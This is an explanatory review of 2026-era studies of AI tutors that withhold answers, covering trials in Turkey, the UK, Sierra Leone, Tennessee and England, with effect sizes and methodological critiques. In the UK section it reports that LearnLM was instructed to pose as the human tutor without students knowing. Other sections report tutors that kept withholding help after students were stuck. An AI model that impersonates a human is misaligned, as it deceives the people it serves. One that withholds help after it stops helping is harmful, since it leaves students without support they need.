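*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 sessions in which university students planned solutions to chemistry problems with a GPT-4o tutor. A student counted as stuck after an error, a hesitant answer or a request for help, and as recovered if their next message was completely correct. Students recovered 39.7% of the time after a first stuck message, but only 18.8% of the time after the sixth or later stuck message in a row. For requests for help, the rate fell from 47% to 12.5%.

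After one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time when the tutor asked another and 39.8% of the time when it addressed their error. Students who left early had mostly been making no progress while the tutor repeatedly asked which concepts they needed. But students who are still stuck after six messages probably knew less to begin with, and the 39.8% comes from only 88 cases, which the tutor, not the researchers, selected. The figures are consistent with the idea that repeated questions stop helping, but they don't prove it.

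A bare instruction to withhold answers may encourage this repetition. When Ahtisham and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 such an instruction and 150 of these messages from stuck students, it responded with a follow-up question every time and never gave part of the answer. They propose that a tutor begin with questions, then address the specific error, then work through part of the problem if the student is still stuck. Their data offer less support for the last step, since students recovered less often after partial answers, perhaps because the tutor gave them to the students in most trouble.

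Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, set an exact limit of three unsuccessful attempts to help with one decision. Their programming tutor, CoMeT, then makes that decision for the student and moves on. One of their examples is whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, which is almost the shirt problem. For the shirt, the steps might be:

1. Ask which price the shop charges the tax on, and point to the order of events in the problem.
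2. Ask again with a hint: "What does the customer owe for the shirt before tax?"
3. Work through a $100 coat at half price with 10% tax, which comes to $55, and ask how that applies to the shirt.
4. Say that the tax goes on the $30, and let the student finish.

If the student uses the help at any point, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind of help for the next difficulty. The fourth step reveals what this student was missing, so it is a leak under the stricter definition. But it comes only after the student has had three chances to reason, and the student still has to calculate the price.

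In a trial, 131 adults each used CoMeT, as well as a tutor that only asked questions and an assistant that answered freely. CoMeT frustrated them less than the question-only tutor. It also gave away the full answer in one session in 16, versus one in six for the question-only tutor, which had an emergency rule for students who were giving up. However, Hou and colleagues didn't count conceding a single decision as giving away the full answer, so CoMeT could concede several and still score well. They also didn't test what the participants had learned.

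Under the three-hint limit, a student who ignores all three hints gets the decision just as a stuck student does, though neither gets the whole solution at once. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a stricter design in which only an instructor can unlock the last level of help. The software limits the help in each reply based on its records of the student and ignores what the student writes, so a student can't get more help by arguing or by explaining a real difficulty. The designers count blocking too much help as a failure, because frustrated students may go back to a chatbot that simply answers.

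## What happened when students used these tutors

Most of the results so far come from simulated students, or from people who read or acted out conversations. At least five trials have tested these tutors with real students. Each trial compared its tutor with something different, and what the tutor was compared with matters as much as the size of the effect.

| Trial | Students | Tutor | Compared with | Outcome |
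|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 839 in high school | GPT-4 with tutoring instructions | Plain GPT-4, or no AI | Exam without AI |
| UK | 165 aged 13–15 | LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each message | Human tutors alone, or written hints | Next questions on the platform |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 aged 13 or over | Gemini's Guided Learning, in teacher-led lessons | Ordinary lessons | Mathematics test |
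| Tennessee | Remedial groups in 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | The usual remedial sessions | Mathematics test |
| England | 149 aged 16–18 | Khanmigo Lite | Human tutor, or web search | Effort, difficulty and stress |

Several of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

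### Turkey: the same model with and without instructions

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had students practise mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a GPT-4 tutor, or without AI (the control group). The tutor had instructions to withhold direct answers, and it gave hints that teachers had designed. All the students then took an exam without help. Students with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group but did worse on the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts their exam scores 0.19 standard deviations below the control group's. Students with the tutor scored 0.01 standard deviations below the control group, which is practically the same.

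This is what the shirt example would predict, because being told the price leaves the student's misconception in place.

Both AI groups used the same model, so the trial shows the effect of instructions but not of training. Either the instruction to withhold answers or the teachers' hints could have made the difference, because the trial didn't test them separately. The tutor only avoided a loss, since students who practised without AI did just as well as those who used it.

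### The UK: LearnLM with a teacher checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran in May and June 2025, in five secondary schools that already used Eedi's mathematics platform. Students on Eedi work through short units of multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. Students in the trial received help whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. Of the 165 students, 91 always received a written hint about their mistake, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM drafted them for the tutor to approve, edit or replace.

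LearnLM's instructions were to be Socratic and not give the answer. They also included the student's wrong answer and the misconception behind it. In the shirt example, they would have included from the start the fact that the student was subtracting percentages, so the trial didn't test whether LearnLM could identify the misconception on its own.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those with changes of one or two characters, nearly always involving an emoji. When the tutors reviewed the edited drafts after the trial, they found nothing harmful and only five factual errors. In one, LearnLM told a student "you're saying 'D) Certain'" when the student had picked "Impossible".

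Tutors edited far more than five drafts, though. About 44% of the edits (roughly one in nine of all drafts) changed the pace of the conversation, and 34% (roughly one in twelve) made the message clearer or fitted it better to the problem. In one case, LearnLM asked a student who had chosen the right answer to explain why it was right, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-sentence explanation. All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM could keep asking questions after a student had lost patience. Students would presumably have got more of those questions if no tutor had reviewed the drafts.

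The table shows how students did after a first wrong answer, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of teaching, because a tutor that just told students the answer would do very well on both. The third is a better test because the student answers the first question of the next unit without help, and that unit covers a new topic that builds on the last one.

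On that question, the sessions with LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), so LearnLM's drafts may have helped a lot, made no difference, or done slight harm. The team puts the probability that they helped at 93.6% and writes of "a clear advantage", but the interval doesn't support such a strong claim. The 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain (interval 4.6 to 15.4). Both results rest on a single question answered on the same day as the tutoring, so they are weak evidence of what students remembered later.

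In Eedi's newsletter, Bibi Groot, who co-led the research at Eedi, offered a working hypothesis for why LearnLM's drafts might have beaten experienced teachers. The human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could, while LearnLM made students look for their own mistake. One tutor said that LearnLM gave the kind of feedback they would give with more time. If the hypothesis is right, the gain may have come simply from asking questions. A human tutor with the same instruction and fewer students might have done equally well, and so might an ordinary Gemini model.

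The trial had no group in which an ordinary Gemini model wrote the drafts, so we can't tell from it what LearnLM's training added. LearnLM also never taught alone. The same 17 tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, which could have reduced the difference between the two kinds of session in their results.

The students also didn't know when they were reading an AI's words. Their consent forms said that tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same either way, and LearnLM had instructions to pose as the human tutor. The LearnLM team had suggested earlier that students make less effort for a chatbot than for a teacher. This trial couldn't test that, and its results may not carry over to a tutor that students know is a chatbot.

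### Sierra Leone: Guided Learning in the classroom

The largest trial of Google's tutor ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools in the Port Loko District of Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, published the results as *Teaching with Gemini* (May 2026). They randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes carried on as usual.

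After about eight weeks of lessons, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher on a mathematics test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to half a standard deviation. The team also converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large mostly because students in those countries usually make little measured progress in a year. In the control classes, scores hardly changed between the two tests.

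The team gives a higher figure of 0.380 SD for students who completed the 12 hours teachers were asked to provide. The calculation assumes that students with fewer hours gained nothing. Someone with ten hours probably did gain something, so 0.380 is likely too high.

#### What else was different

Guided Learning was only one part of the lesson. The teacher introduced the topic, and then students worked in pairs on a tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes. Afterwards the class discussed what they had found and the teacher summed up. Teachers prepared the first prompts for students to type and wrote question stems on the board. The control classes had ordinary lessons without any of this.

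All the teachers had the same training before they learned which classes would use Gemini, so differences in training don't explain the extra gain. But it could still have come from the tablets, the pair work, the better-planned lessons or the students' excitement. Teachers said that students rushed to class. The teachers also said that they used Gemini to prepare lessons and learned new ways to explain fractions and ratios from it, so part of the gain may have come through their teaching. The team says that the trial tested the whole package and that the teachers' work was as essential as Gemini. To isolate the tutor's effect, a trial would need control classes with the same tablets, pairs and lesson plans but different software.

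The team let the app update as it would in any classroom, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. It is therefore impossible to tell which model produced the result.

#### How solid the estimate is

By chance, the Guided Learning classes started 0.17 SD behind the others. Without adjustment for this gap, the estimated effect is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for starting scores is normal practice and makes the estimate more precise. Comparing each group's progress instead gives 0.317 SD. The effect is positive with all of these methods, but whether it is statistically significant depends on which one is used.

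Attrition is a smaller concern. The main analysis covers the 1,423 students who took both tests. The follow-up rate was 93.3% in the Guided Learning classes and 90.7% in the control classes. Even if the extra Guided Learning students who stayed scored one standard deviation above their classmates, they would raise their group's average by only about 0.03 SD.

Students who began with higher scores benefited more, by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each extra SD in their starting score. By the team's figures, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The team says this pattern is the opposite of what it wants.

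> The difference between grades is larger still, and it appears only in the appendix.

The effect was about +0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7, where students did slightly worse than their control group. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to put much trust in such a small negative effect. But the overall gain of 0.258 SD came entirely from grade 8, so a school considering buying tablets for grade 7 can't assume it would see a similar gain.

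#### What Gemini wrote

The team analysed 113,344 messages between students and Gemini. It classed 76.4% of Gemini's messages as scaffolding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions. Most of the rest were messages such as greetings and clarifications. Unlike ordinary users of the Gemini app, the students couldn't switch Guided Learning off.

Another Gemini model did the sorting, and its categories are crude. "What could you do differently?" and "Which price does the shop charge the tax on?" would probably both count as scaffolding questions. The recipe for the shirt might count too, if Gemini ended it by asking for the total. The 76.4% shows that Gemini kept asking questions, but not how many were productive.

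In the first week, conversations in which students mainly wanted the answer made up 25% of the messages. That share fell to 3% by the third week and stayed below 10%. Perhaps students learned that asking for answers didn't work, but the teacher walking round the room may also have discouraged them.

#### Google's part in the study

Google led the research, and a member of its team led the writing of the report. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the work. As safeguards, the team registered its analysis plan in advance, and Fab AI led the impact evaluation. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, so it is hard to see how anyone could have biased the scores. The report could still emphasize some results over others, as it did with the grade 7 result. An independent replication would be very useful. Google says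 it is running more trials in other countries.

### Tennessee: a tutor that students mostly ignored

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a much smaller effect from a trial that ran for two school years. In 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily mathematics sessions for students who were behind. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

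Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD in a school year, rising to 0.08 SD in the second year. The estimate for a student who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low compared this with earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo and found about the same gain per hour of practice, so the practice alone could account for the whole gain.

The message records suggest that this is because students made little use of Khanmigo. Almost every student (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but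 this had no visible effect on how often students wrote.

Neagu and colleagues found that many students ignore the tutor's lead when they use chatbots in practice. In Tennessee, most students didn't start a conversation at all, so even a perfect question from the tutor couldn't have helped them.

The results differ strikingly from those in Sierra Leone, but the two trials also differed in almost every other way, including the country, the tutor and what the control students were doing. It seems important that in Sierra Leone the lesson consisted of talking to Gemini, with a partner and a prompt from the teacher, while students in Tennessee could finish the session without using the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a small experiment in one class, sometimes requiring students to use an AI tutor after a mistake. The AI's help made the next answer more accurate, but its effect on a short test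 a week later was small and uncertain.

### Sixth-formers: more effort and more stress

Researchers at Cambridge, led by Megan Ennion, studied how it feels to work with such a tutor. They gave 149 students at an English sixth-form college problems that were deliberately above A-level standard. They randomly assigned each student a human tutor, Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Neither the human tutors nor Khanmigo Lite was meant to give answers. The study is in the British Journal of Educational Technology, and the figures here come from a report by News Anyway.

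After two 20-minute rounds, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo Lite and 32% of those who had searched the web. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three, ten and sixteen people. Students with Khanmigo Lite said they had pushed themselves significantly harder than students with a human tutor did. Students with a human tutor attempted the most problems and found the second round 0.39 points easier than the first on a five-point scale, compared with 0.16 points for Khanmigo Lite and 0.15 for web search.

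The researchers call the AI a "relentless digital coach". They think it kept students going but was worse than a teacher at finding what was blocking them, so the work never got much easier. The UK tutors similarly said that LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience.

More effort might be good if the student is working through the difficult part, but a student who can't make sense of a question also works hard. The University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same project, lists effort, perseverance, resilience and challenge-seeking as the behaviours of interest. Students in all three groups chose similar follow-up problems, so the kind of help made no difference to challenge-seeking. The press report mentions no test of what students had learned. The study covered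 one session at one college, and the researchers warn against assuming that the results apply to other chatbots or teachers.

### Does guiding students pay off?

Contractor and Reyes collected 14 experiments that gave students AI during a learning task and then tested them without it. On average, these students scored 0.19 SD higher than students who hadn't had AI, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The set includes the experiments in Turkey and Sierra Leone but not the UK trial, because its control students had hints or human tutors.

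Many of the experiments used ordinary chatbots with no Socratic instructions, and some of those chatbots did well. In Contractor and Reyes's own study, which is not in the average, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI, nearly always ChatGPT, scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead, just short of statistical significance. Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. Those who only had it do their writing lost their advantage by the second week, but there were only about six of them.

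So an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning the way it did in Turkey. Students may need a clear explanation to understand gene editing, whereas those practising percentages need to do the calculations themselves.

Some experiments compared more guided use of AI with freer use and included a group without AI. The table shows the effect of each kind of use relative to the group without AI, as Contractor and Reyes report it.

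| Experiment | Free use | Guided use | What the guidance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 | The tutor withheld answers and gave hints |
| Munich, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 | The tutor gave scaffolded help |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 0.09 | 0.86 | Students followed a set structure for their prompts |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | 0.04 | −0.12 | Students read brief advice on using AI to learn |
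| Berlin, economics | 0.34 | 0.13 | Students read alone for ten minutes first |

Guided use did better in two of the five experiments. The very large effect comes from a study of 95 students split between three groups, so it is probably an overestimate. Contractor and Reyes count two more experiments that lacked a comparable no-AI group, in which guidance raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.22 SD.

Only the Turkish and Munich experiments changed how the tutor behaved, and their results differ. In Munich, 275 programming students did better on the exercise with either kind of AI, but neither group learned more than students without AI. A tutor that withholds answers can clearly protect students' learning from a chatbot that does their homework, but the evidence that students learn more with such a tutor than without AI is much weaker.

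### Rubric scores and training are still untested

Developers choose between tutors by their rubric scores, so it matters whether a higher score means that students learn more. To find out, researchers would have to score many conversations and compare the scores with how the same students later did on their own. Google's trials came close to this, but in Sierra Leone, students shared devices and different pairs used the same device from lesson to lesson, so the team couldn't connect a conversation to any student's test result. The team plans to link particular tutoring moves to learning in future trials. In the UK, the platform recorded every message and answer, but whether higher-scoring conversations led to more learning wasn't among the four questions the team set out to study.

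The indirect evidence is mixed. Judges using a rubric like LearnLM's would presumably have preferred the guarded tutor to plain GPT-4 in Turkey, and students who used it did do better. The judges would probably also have preferred the scaffolded tutor in Munich, but it made no difference there. In Tennessee, scoring Khanmigo's replies with a rubric would not have revealed the main problem, which was that students rarely asked Khanmigo for help.

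The trials above also don't compare a model trained to tutor with the same model before that training. Going by Contractor and Reyes's descriptions, neither do any of the 14 experiments. The StudentSim and TACT projects did show people differently trained versions of a tutor, but those people gave ratings and took no test afterwards.

Such a trial would be simple to design but hard to make large enough. Both models would get the same Socratic instructions, students would get one or the other at random, and everyone would later solve new problems alone. By a standard calculation, an experiment like the UK one would need about 1,200 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5.5 points. The UK comparison on new topics had 376 sessions with human tutors and 328 with LearnLM. The gap between two versions of Gemini with the same instructions could easily be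 smaller than 5.5 points, and detecting it would then take many more than 1,200 sessions per group.
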